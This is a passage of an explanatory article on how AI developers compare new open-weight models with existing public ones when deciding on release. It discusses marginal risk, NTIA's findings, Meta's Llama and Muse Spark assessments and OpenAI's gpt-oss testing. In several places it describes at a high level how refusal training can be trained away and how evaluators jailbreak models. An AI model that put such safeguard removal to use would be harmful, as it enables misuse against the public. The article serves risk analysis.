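# Existing open-weight models as baselines in decisions to release new AI models

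## What does it mean to judge a new model against models already public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. A model is called closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets the public use it only through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests). Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of at least some of their models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019.

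Before publishing a powerful model, a developer has to judge how much harm people could do with it. Developers often argue that comparable models are already public, so one more changes little. The existing model in such a comparison is called the baseline model. Meta reasoned this way about its Llama models, and OpenAI did so in part about gpt-oss, the pair of models it published in 2025. Whether the reasoning holds depends on what the developer compares with what.

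### Why publishing weights is a special decision

Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, let researchers study the model's internals, and let a small team adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. But developers cannot recall weights once they release them, so they have only one chance to get the decision right.

A company that finds criminals using its closed model can restrict the model, patch it or switch it off. It can't do any of this once it has published the model's weights. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or rehosted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available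 Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. Someone who runs it on their own computer sends nothing back, so the developer can neither notice abuse nor ban the abuser. (Companies that host open models for customers do know which models they run, and could help.)

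Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train that behaviour away. Most people lack the skill or motive to do this. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework together.

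Users also write prompts that trick closed models into answering requests they are meant to refuse. Some providers sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), which can weaken refusals too. But the provider of a closed model can still act when it learns of the problem.

So a decision to publish rests almost entirely on what the developer knows beforehand. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), cites the lack of remedies after release as a reason to give more weight to "differential harm", meaning the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of remedies. It argues that open releases should not depend on comparisons with earlier ones, which it calls a "slippery slope".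 Both conclusions have some merit. It would be unrealistic to ignore public models that nobody can withdraw, but any mistake in adding to them is also permanent.

### Thresholds, uplift and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards or no release. One example is the point at which a model could take a novice through most of the work of making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have numerical risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks nearly that well, so Koessler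 and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Both cases use a fixed threshold. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses when judged against such a threshold, regardless of what other models can do.

Uplift is the improvement a model gives a person at a harmful task over what they could do without it. Marginal risk carries the same idea from one person to the whole of society. If R stands for expected harm, counting both how likely it is and how bad, then

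marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(world without it).

Subtracting the baseline risk from the risk with a new model is trivial, and nearly all the disagreement is about what the baseline should be. Suppose that 1,000 people with bad intentions and little training attempt the same harmful project every year, and that 60 of them succeed if they use a new open-weight model. The number of successes the model adds is 60 minus the number who would have succeeded without it.

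| What the 1,000 would otherwise use | Successes without the new model | Successes the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all, and nothing online | 5 | 55 |
| Web search | 30 | 30 |
| Closed models behind an interface, which refuse many requests | 40 | 20 |
| Other open-weight models, with refusals trained away | 58 | 2 |

Two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still report 55 and 2 if they use different rows of the table. Strictly, only the last row fits the formula, because all of these tools would be available without the release and a sensible attacker would pick the best. This assumes that attackers know about the existing open models and can run them, which someone should check. The other rows measure different things. The web-search row measures what AI of this kind adds to the internet, and the closed-model row roughly measures what publishing the weights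 adds to offering a model through an interface.

In biosecurity, comparing models with a baseline changed a policy conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues describe the case in a post introducing the framework discussed below. In 2023, researchers at MIT studied what a malicious user could learn from an open model about pandemic pathogens, and concluded that avoiding the spread of weights appeared necessary. They had not compared the model's information with what is on the web. RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison in separate studies, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Those studies tested the models of that time, so their results don't carry over to later ones.

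### The 2024 framework, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written by 25 researchers at 16 organisations, sets out the most influential framework for making such comparisons. The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how before deciding what to protect. It has six steps, and the paper applies them all to two misuses: finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

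1. Name the threat: which misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who, with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad for this, since finding vulnerabilities and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Makers of fake sexual images had Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and users of a single Telegram bot had already generated over 100,000 such images of women.
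3. Establish the defences that exist without open models. Companies layer their security and pay outsiders to report bugs. Against the images, a nonprofit coordinates takedowns across online platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. For vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. For the images there were documented victims. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could then use the results.
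5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Defenders can find and patch vulnerabilities with the same models. Many image models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but acting against versions tailored for abuse is.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The vulnerability analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence won't shift much as models improve.

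The verdicts were low marginal risk for vulnerability detection and considerable marginal risk for the images. The first applies to the models of February 2024, and it could be overturned if the assumptions listed in step six fail. Still, two misuses of the same kind of technology received opposite verdicts, which is a good reason to distrust any single statement that "the marginal risk of open models" is high or low.

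Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. The studies covered spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to their victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biosecurity, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models across these misuses. They added that an incomplete study doesn't show, on its own, that open models increase the risk, though being incomplete doesn't make it wrong.

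People who favour open release tend to quote only one side of this finding. If the evidence can't show that marginal risk is high, it can't show that it is low either. Kapoor and colleagues addressed the finding mainly to researchers who warned of dangers and hadn't compared them with anything. In a release decision, the developer is the one making a claim about marginal risk, so the developer has to address the gap in the evidence. A table of test scores beside those of other models bears only on steps two and four of the framework and leaves out the attackers, the defences and the assumptions.

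Kapoor and colleagues also did not offer the framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that someone has already identified.

The evidence has improved little since. Tse and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the counterfactual risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

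### What the US government concluded

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. NTIA handled the work, collecting 332 public comments and publishing its report in July 2024. Commenters, including Meta, broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right way to assess these models. Meta asked for comparisons with older technologies and with closed models. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be evaluated by marginal risk.

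The definition in NTIA's *Background* chapter is demanding. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- it is greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
- it comes from future open models over and above those already released.

In the invented case above, a risk would have to remain in every row of the table, which in practice means the last one. NTIA included the third condition because a restriction works best on models that aren't out yet, since a government can't un-release a model.

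NTIA then conceded that risks meeting all three conditions are hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models after release, which provides a baseline but little information about the next model. NTIA's chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* states that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what future models could do. Worse, the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability.

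NTIA in effect adopted marginal risk as its standard, but it found the evidence insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting access later. Leading closed models would serve as an early warning, since similar abilities were likely to appear in open models within months or years.

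### "Below the threshold" and "no worse than what exists"

A developer can defend a release with an absolute claim, that the model stays below a threshold of dangerous capability, or with a relative claim, that the model is no more dangerous than what people can already get.

The absolute claim is that the new model's capability at some dangerous task is below a threshold. The relative claim is that its capability is no higher than that of the best public alternative. Neither implies the other. Suppose capability is measured in successes per 1,000 attempts and the threshold is 50. If the new model and the best public one both score 58, the relative claim is true but the absolute claim is false. If the new model scores 40 and the best alternative scores 10, the new model is below the threshold, yet releasing it quadruples the number of successes per 1,000 attempts.

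NTIA anticipated the first of these cases. It defended considering marginal risk as a way to protect open models from stricter rules than those for equally risky alternatives, but added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The relative claim implies the absolute one if the baseline model is itself below the threshold (b < T). Somebody has to test whether it is, trying as hard to bring out the baseline's dangerous abilities as a determined attacker would. Without that test, a new model could be "no worse than what exists" and still pose any level of danger.

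The two claims can also be hard to separate in practice, because a threshold may itself be defined relative to a baseline. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". If the existing risk includes what other companies' open models already make possible, then the threshold T rises whenever the baseline b does, and a developer can truthfully report that a model is below a threshold it would have exceeded a year earlier.

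## How did Meta justify Llama, and what changed with its Muse models?

Meta has twice changed the baseline it measures its models against. When it published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it mainly compared people who used the model with people who used a search engine. From February 2025, the baseline in its rules was everything already available, including other AI models. Since April 2026, it has been a world without general-purpose AI. In the table for the invented case of the 1,000 attackers, these baselines correspond to the web-search row, then the open-model row, then the web-search row again.

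Within weeks of the return, Meta rated its new model Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology, although a public open-weight model had done about as well in Meta's tests. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added no risk beyond what the public model already posed.

### Llama 3.1 against the search engine

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's papers call it Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the release, describes two uplift studies with human participants, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

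For the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone had an hour for each of two challenges of similar difficulty on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. They could use the internet but no language model in the first challenge, and both the internet and Llama 3 405B in the second. Meta recorded how many phases of an attack each person completed, from mapping the network to gaining higher access rights, and how long they took.

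*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's companion paper on cyber risk, gives fuller results. Novices using the model completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts using it completed 6% fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster on each. None of the differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

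A 22% gain isn't obviously marginal, though. It wasn't statistically significant because individual results varied so much, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could only have detected large effects. Everyone had the model in the second hour, so novices may have improved simply because they had just practised. Other problems would have reduced the gain. Some participants ran short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model because the observers wanted its complete output. The net effect of these problems is unknown. The study makes a dramatic benefit from Llama 3 405B unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

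In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, software for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

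Meta found no significant uplift, whether it pooled all the teams or looked separately at each model size (70 billion and 405 billion parameters) or each type of scenario (chemical and biological). It judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely across the "ecosystem" of available tools. But Meta didn't publish the number of teams or their scores. It calculated in advance that the sample was large enough, but didn't report the smallest effect the sample could detect.

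Both studies used the internet without a language model as the baseline, and no participant used a rival model. This made Meta's claim stronger than an argument from marginal risk requires. If Llama gives an attacker no advantage over the internet alone, it also gives none over the internet plus every other public model, assuming that extra tools don't make an attacker less capable. Because the claim didn't rest on other developers' models, nobody needed to check how dangerous they were.

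This is the best argument Meta made for any of its releases, but it has a statistical weakness. It could also work only for a time. Language models were going to improve at chemistry and hacking faster than search engines, so a Llama model was bound to outperform search engines eventually.

### Where Meta compared Llama with other models

The comparison with public models did appear in 2024, in the less prominent tests, including one on spear-phishing. Wan and colleagues had each model try to persuade an imaginary victim, played by another language model, to do something like open a malicious file. They ran 250 conversations for each model, and a language model judged how persuasive the attacker had been. Four people also graded ten conversations per model on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model was which.

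The human graders gave OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo an average score of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62, and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22b 1.53. The automated judge rated both GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues inferred that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than the alternatives already available to the public.

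The tests sensibly used a helpful-only version of Llama, one trained not to refuse requests, so that safety training wouldn't hide what the model could do. The write-up doesn't describe doing the same for the rival models. If safety training hid some of their abilities, Llama would look more dangerous by comparison, which would bias the results against Meta's conclusion.

The measure itself is less reliable. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3 70B plays the role of the victim and also judges whether each attempt succeeded. It rated 24% of its own attempts as successful, but only 14% of those by the much larger Llama 3 405B. The stronger model may really be that much worse at persuasion, but that would be odd. A test that ranks models this way is weak evidence that two of them are equally dangerous.

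In another test, where models had to exploit flaws in small, artificial programs, Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22% and did best of all the models tested. For this result, Wan and colleagues changed the baseline from other models to conventional tools. They argued that the result was not a breakthrough, and that there was no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools at finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

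Both arguments may have been correct, but Meta compared Llama with other models where it was level or behind, and with conventional tools where it was ahead. A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the score will nearly always find one that the new model doesn't beat. Developers can avoid this by deciding, before running the test, which comparison they will use and how large a lead would count against release.

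Meta also had evidence that didn't depend on a comparison with other models. It let the two larger Llama models issue their own commands to try to break into a Windows machine with known weaknesses. They found the machine's open ports and services but failed every time they tried to exploit one, which is more reassuring than a tie with GPT-4 Turbo.

This evidence has a gap that matters particularly for open weights. Wan and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models for hacking, and they used only simple prompts and software around the models. They acknowledged that attackers who put more work into these things might do better. Some of their proposed safeguards have a similar problem. They recommended that cloud companies run Llama with Llama Guard 3, a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with attacks, but someone who has downloaded Llama to attack people will leave the filter off.

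### Zuckerberg's letter and the Llama 4 card

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the wider case for openness in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. On deliberate misuse, he started from the same baseline as the two uplift studies. He argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the first question is whether a model can help someone do more harm than they could with what they can quickly find through a search engine.

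His other arguments had little to do with marginal risk. He thought that if AI were widely available, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check. He also argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from hostile states, whose spies could steal them anyway, and that universities, start-ups and small businesses would miss out. These are serious reasons to accept some added risk in exchange for other benefits, but they don't show that the added risk is small or help a developer decide when to stop publishing weights. Only the search-engine test could do that, because a model can fail it.

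Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 with much less evidence. The model card, a short document that accompanies a release, described expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but didn't give the results. For cyberattacks, Meta tested Llama 4 and "peer models" on a set of challenges and concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. The card included no scores from these challenges, so outsiders couldn't tell how Llama 4 compared with its peers or how much Meta had relied on the comparison.

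### The 2025 framework: what would happen without this model?

By the time of Llama 4, Meta had written rules for such decisions. Meta (2025), in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, listed catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent. One was the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome Meta described one or more threat scenarios, meaning ways in which someone might bring it about with the help of AI. It then gave a model one of three ratings:

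- Critical, if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing it.
- High, if the model gave significant uplift towards a scenario but didn't enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release it, and would work to bring the risk down to moderate.
- Moderate, if it gave no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

Under Meta's definition, a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, and it has a well-known problem with duplicate causes. Suppose two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, because the house would still have burned without it. Similarly, if two AI models are equally dangerous, each developer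 can truthfully say that its own model is not uniquely enabling because the other model exists.

Existing models could also affect which outcomes the framework counted as catastrophic. An outcome counted only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could currently bring it about with "existing tools and resources" at the same scale and cost and with the same skills. Meta didn't exclude AI from those resources, and it reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met the criteria. As worded, the framework could therefore have let Meta stop treating a certain weapon as a catastrophic outcome as soon as somebody published a model that could help novices make it.

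Meta also defined an uplift study as an experiment in which the control group has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In the Llama 3 studies, the control group had only the internet. In the invented case from earlier, adding existing AI models to the control group's resources reduces the apparent effect of the same model from 30 extra successes to 2.

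For each new model, Meta picked a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', based on expected capabilities, uses and computing needs. During training, it used the class to track the new model's development, decide which evaluations to run and choose safeguards. Meta would hold a special exercise to look for new dangers if it expected a model to go well beyond the current frontier, but not if the model merely kept pace with the class.

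This reasoning has some merit. Meta built the framework around real harm, and releasing a model that changes nothing does no harm. It would be strange to forbid one company from publishing what anyone can already download from another. But the framework had no step for checking whether the models in the reference class were themselves safe. It also had no numerical thresholds, which Meta said the science of evaluation couldn't yet support, so experts and senior managers had to judge whether uplift was "significant".

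### The 2026 framework: is this model a material factor?

Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source as it pursued more powerful AI. Meta's new rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. The framework keeps the structure of outcomes, scenarios and three ratings, but it changes nearly every phrase that had made other developers' models a factor.

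A model now rates high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways a model can be rated critical. American courts made a similar change in cases like that of the two fires. They ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage, and under that test both are.

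Meta also changed its definition of "net new". It now asks whether someone could bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI", which removes every other company's language model from the baseline. Meta's list of key changes at the end of the document includes the new "substantially contribute" standard but omits the new wording of "net new", which arguably matters just as much.

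Meta now commits to evaluating comparable models and publishing the results in a "preparedness report" for each major release, to give "comparative context". These comparisons are now mandatory, but the ratings no longer formally depend on them.

In other respects the new framework is looser. In 2025, the heading for a high rating was "Do not release", and the heading for a critical rating was "Stop development". They are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the headings suggest, since the old rules also let Meta reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Still, Meta softened the wording at the same time as it made it easier for a model to be rated high.

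Meta also dropped its 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models". The 2026 framework lists model weights among the things Meta benefits from sharing, as long as sharing them is consistent with the framework's processes.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a public open-weight model can already guide a small group of untrained people through making a chemical weapon that they couldn't have made without AI. Meta then builds a model that does this exactly as well and wants to publish the weights.

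| Question | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome count as net new? | No, because people can already achieve it with an existing model | Yes, because they couldn't achieve it without general-purpose AI |
| Would the scenario occur without Meta's model? | Yes, so the model isn't uniquely enabling | This no longer decides whether the model rates high |
| Does the model provide uplift or contribute? | No uplift over a control group that has the public model | Yes, if it is a material factor for those who use it |
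| Rating before safeguards | Moderate | High |
| What Meta may do | Release it | Release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |

The answers for 2025 assume that Meta gives the control group the public model and tries as hard to get results from it as from its own. They also assume that Meta reads its own rules literally, though it might have been more cautious. Meta could also have concluded that the framework didn't apply. In the introduction, Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the appendix defnes frontier AI as only those that "exceed" them, which excludes a model that equals the best public one.

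Meta has closed most of that gap. The 2026 framework covers a new model in any of the following cases:

- it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or than the most advanced ones;
- it is likely to match or exceed a model that Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe;
- Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

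A smaller model that matched a public model could still go unassessed if Meta had never assessed the public model and already had one as capable of its own.

The relative argument hasn't completely disappeared from the 2026 text either. The text keeps the old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has existing AI models. Such a study of the imaginary chemical-weapons model would find no uplift, and Meta would have to decide whether that outweighed the rest of the framework. The cyber scenarios are also ambiguous. They refer to attacks that cost much less than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", but Meta defines frontier AI as models it is developing itself. Read literally, this leaves everybody else's models in the baseline. That is probably a drafting error, since it would contradict the new wording of "net new".

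### Muse Spark: high risk, and no worse than a public model

Muse Spark is the first of Meta's Muse models, which followed Llama. It runs Meta's assistant, Meta AI. At launch, Meta kept the weights private and offered no API. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, applies the new framework from three weeks earlier.

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower for cyber risk and for loss of control. For chemical and biological risk, it rated the model without safeguards high risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, a British AI company, and outside specialists. They called the tasks "bottlenecks" because each represents a difficulty that would normally stop or delay an attacker. Fifteen tasks concern chemical agents, 16 concern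 biological agents, and 13 concern the practical side of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection.

Because the tasks contain dangerous information, Meta ran them on an isolated cluster of computers. This ruled out comparison with closed models, which Meta could reach only through other companies' servers. But it could load open-weight models onto the cluster, and it chose three, which it calls OSS Models A, B and C without identifying them. Meta writes that Model A performs near the top of current open-weight models on widely used tests.

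All the models, including the helpful-only version of Muse Spark, refused many of the questions. Meta therefore used the same jailbreak on each, a rewritten set of instructions that forbade refusals. It sampled up to ten useful answers per task and graded them against an expert-written scoring guide. Meta labelled a result "possibly enabling" if the answers earned an average of at least 50% of the available points, and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model averaged at least 50%.

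| Bottleneck tasks | Muse Spark | OSS Model A | OSS Model B | OSS Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Model A, which anyone can download, beat Muse Spark on the biological tasks, tied with it on the operational ones and came second on the chemical ones. (Meta left out the tasks that Model C refused, so Model C's totals are smaller.) Meta could have cited the biological and operational results as evidence that Muse Spark was no more dangerous than existing models.

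It would have been a poor demonstration, however. The gaps between the two models amount to one biological task and two chemical ones, and sets of 15 or 16 tasks are far too small to show whether such gaps are real. Several of the chemical synthesis tasks also shared a format, so they weren't fully independent. Meta used Model A to mark all the answers, including Model A's own. Language models sometimes give higher marks to answers that resemble their own, which could have raised Model A's scores and made the two models look closer than they are, particularly in biology. Meta used the same marker throughout for consistency, but a second one would have been a useful check.

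None of this affected the rating, because Meta didn't use the comparison to excuse the model. It wrote that it focused mostly on Muse Spark's "absolute performance". It also asked a separate group of specialists to review some of the tasks and answers, and they agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers if nothing restrained it. Meta treated the scores as a lower bound because the models had no internet access or other tools.

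Meta used the other models to check the tasks themselves. Model A did far better than Models B and C, which Meta took as a sign that the tasks could be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones. This is a good use for a baseline model, and it doesn't require assuming that the baseline is safe. The results suggest that Model A isn't. If results on half of the biological tasks and two-thirds of the chemical ones are enough to help make Muse Spark high risk, then Model A has a similar problem, and no company can add safeguards to the copies that people have already downloaded.

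Muse Spark's safeguards can prevent harm even when less restrictive open-weight models are available. According to Meta, its assistant refuses 98.0% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about biological threats. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refuses 21.2% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 refuses 13.3%. A strict believer in marginal risk could therefore question Meta's safeguards, since anyone Meta AI turns away can use another model. But Meta's high-risk scenarios include small groups with little skill. Some of those people would try an assistant already on their phones but would never rent the hardware for a large open model and work out how to jailbreak it.

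So Meta declined to use the relative argument when it had the data to make it. It is less clear how much credit Meta deserves, because the absolute standard didn't prevent the launch and the decision is therefore little evidence of Meta's commitment to that standard. Muse Spark ran on Meta's own servers, where filters, monitoring and refusals could all reduce risk, and Meta launched it with a residual risk that it rated moderate or lower.

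### Which test shows that two models are equal?

The other biological tests in the assessment were proxy evaluations, which measure legitimate scientific skills as a sign of dangerous ones. For these, Meta named the two open-weight models it included, Kimi K2.5 and its own Llama 4 Maverick, which it had published a year earlier. The results depended heavily on the choice of test.

| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
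|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology) | 88.4% | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses) | 49.7% | 41.6% | 26.1% |

Muse Spark scores 2.5 percentage points higher than Llama 4 on WMDP-Bio, but nearly twice as high on the virology test. If Meta had run only WMDP-Bio, it could have argued that Muse Spark was roughly as capable as a model it had already released openly. Meta notes that frontier models have largely saturated WMDP, meaning that they all score so close to the top that the test barely distinguishes them. Any new model will therefore look similar to existing ones on a saturated test.

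Meta did rely partly on comparisons with other models in its cyber assessment. It noted that Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. On social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information), Muse Spark scored 57.3, against 54.0 for Kimi K2.5, 47.2 for Qwen3 and 41.2 for DeepSeek V3. Meta described this as roughly within the range of comparable models and not "a step-change in capability". That description is generous, because Muse Spark scored highest of the four, though it led Kimi by only about three points.

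Other evidence supported the cyber rating more firmly. Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines, though it solved 70% of the isolated steps. Under the new framework, one complete, undetected attack on a realistic network would be an example of high-risk performance. This standard is fixed, so the result doesn't depend on what Kimi or Claude can do.

### What the 2026 framework requires for open weights

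Meta's assessment of Muse Spark can't justify publishing the model's weights, and Meta doesn't claim that it can. Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced groups develop new kinds of biological weapons, though it believed the risks there might be similar.

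Meta has committed to further work for an open-weight release. It will train the model on the relevant dangerous subject to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. When it judges whether the safeguards are strong enough, it will assume that attackers can keep training the model after release. It will also update the preparedness report if it moves a model from closed deployment to open weights. These commitments are an improvement on 2024, when Wan and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models they tested for autonomous attacks.

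A harder problem arises if Meta rates an open-weight model high, because it would have to bring the risk down to moderate before release. The framework's main chemical and biological safeguards are training the model to refuse and adding systems that block dangerous answers. Its illustrative standard is a refusal rate of at least 80% on BioTIER, and at least 40% under typical attacks. A model could meet that standard at release and fail it within a week, once somebody had trained the refusals away. Given the framework's own assumptions about attackers, Meta shouldn't treat such refusals as much of a reduction in risk.

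Meta could try to remove the dangerous knowledge, for instance by leaving it out of the training data. Otherwise it would have to keep the weights private or find another reason to call the remaining risk moderate. The framework allows for one such reason, because Meta considers evaluations of "other relevant models" and incidents involving them when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At that stage, it could cite a public model as capable as OSS Model A and argue that one more would make little difference. The framework doesn't specify how much weight decision-makers should give that argument.

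## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss, and what did the comparison show?

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They kept this version private and compared its test scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. They also compared its biology scores with those of other companies' open-weight models.

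The dangerous version of gpt-oss stayed below the level at which OpenAI promises extra safeguards. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the dangerous version's score. But gpt-oss had its clearest lead over those models in troubleshooting laboratory work, and its shortfall in that same skill kept it below the threshold.

### The questions OpenAI asked

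OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out three questions about the larger model:

- Does it reach "High" capability, as released, in any of the categories of danger that OpenAI tracks?
- Could an attacker fine-tune it to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

OpenAI answered no to all three questions. Two were about absolute risk (whether the model reaches High on its own or with an attacker's help), and the third was about marginal risk (whether it advances open models).

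OpenAI first made the case that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, then compared it with public models as an additional check. With this check, OpenAI could identify a model that stays below the threshold but is far more capable than anything already public. Under Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, Meta could use a comparison with public models to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

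OpenAI asked whether the release would advance open models' abilities in only one area, biology, where it had found gpt-oss most capable. It didn't ask the same about hacking. It also ran these tests only on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. That is reasonable, since the smaller model did worse on most general tests, but an attacker would find the smaller one easier to run. It needs about 16 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs a single data-centre chip with 80 GB.

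### What "High" means

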